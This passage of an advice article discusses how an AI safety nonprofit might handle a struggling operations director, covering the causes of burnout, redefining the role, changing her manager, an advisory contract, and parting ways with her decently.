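The cause of the strain matters to an employer. One forum commenter used an AI model to look for comparable figures on early-career academics and found a survey in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. If that comparison holds, some of the distress in AI safety may come from short contracts and competition for jobs, not just fear of catastrophe. Another commenter objected that AI safety is better funded than academia, although many of its fellowships last only a few months.

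An employer can extend a contract or take away some work, though it can't make the risk from AI less frightening. If the operations director's work recovers after three lighter weeks, the job was probably too big. The executive director should also consider whether he is the exhausted one, particularly if he keeps canceling their meetings.

### Changing the job or ending it

If the problem remains after these checks, the organization's main options are to redefine the role, change the hire's manager, move her to a contract or advisory post, or part ways with her.

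Giving someone a second chance in another unit can work. At the investment bank, people who moved sideways had usually done poorly in their old unit. They initially did better in the new one than outside hires, and they were promoted faster than any other group. The bank also dismissed them more often than people it had promoted, so Bidwell suggests that those who struggled again didn't last long. But the bank presumably transferred people it still had hopes for, and it had many more units to move them to than a nonprofit has.

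Redefining the role makes sense when the hire is good at most of the job. She might keep finance, contracts and HR while a research manager takes over the search for researchers. The executive director needs to tell her colleagues about the change himself, or they will guess at the reason. If he has to redefine the role again three months later, the role probably wasn't the problem.

Changing the hire's manager can help if she works badly with her current one but well with everyone else. A team of 25 may have only one other person senior enough to manage her, such as a chief operating officer. Changing managers won't settle a disagreement about strategy, because the new manager has to carry out the same plan.

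A contract or advisory post suits someone whose knowledge the organization needs for only a few days a month. For example, she could spend two days a month for half a year overseeing the audit and training a junior finance manager. The post needs set tasks, pay and an end date. Without them, it can become a polite way of ignoring her, and she may turn down other work while she waits to be consulted.

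Parting ways is probably right if the hire still lacks a central skill after getting help, or disagrees with a strategy that affects most of their work. INSEAD Knowledge's *Transfer, promote or hire?*, a commentary on Bidwell's study, argues that firms that hire many people from outside should at least keep them for a long time. An employer that lets someone go after nine months has paid for the slow start and gets none of the later improvement. That is a good reason to be patient only if the person is improving.

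Employers that can let people go decently can take more risks in hiring. The forum commenter from regulated financial services said firms there limit the harm from bad hires partly through good performance management after hiring. A nonprofit without it has more reason to be wary of candidates with unfamiliar backgrounds.

Before the executive director tells the operations director that she is being let go, an employment lawyer should check his reasons and the paperwork. The two directors can then agree on a leaving date, a handover, and what each will tell other people, because the field is small and people will soon ask them both about it. If she was good at finance but the job turned out to need a recruiter, he should say so in her reference.
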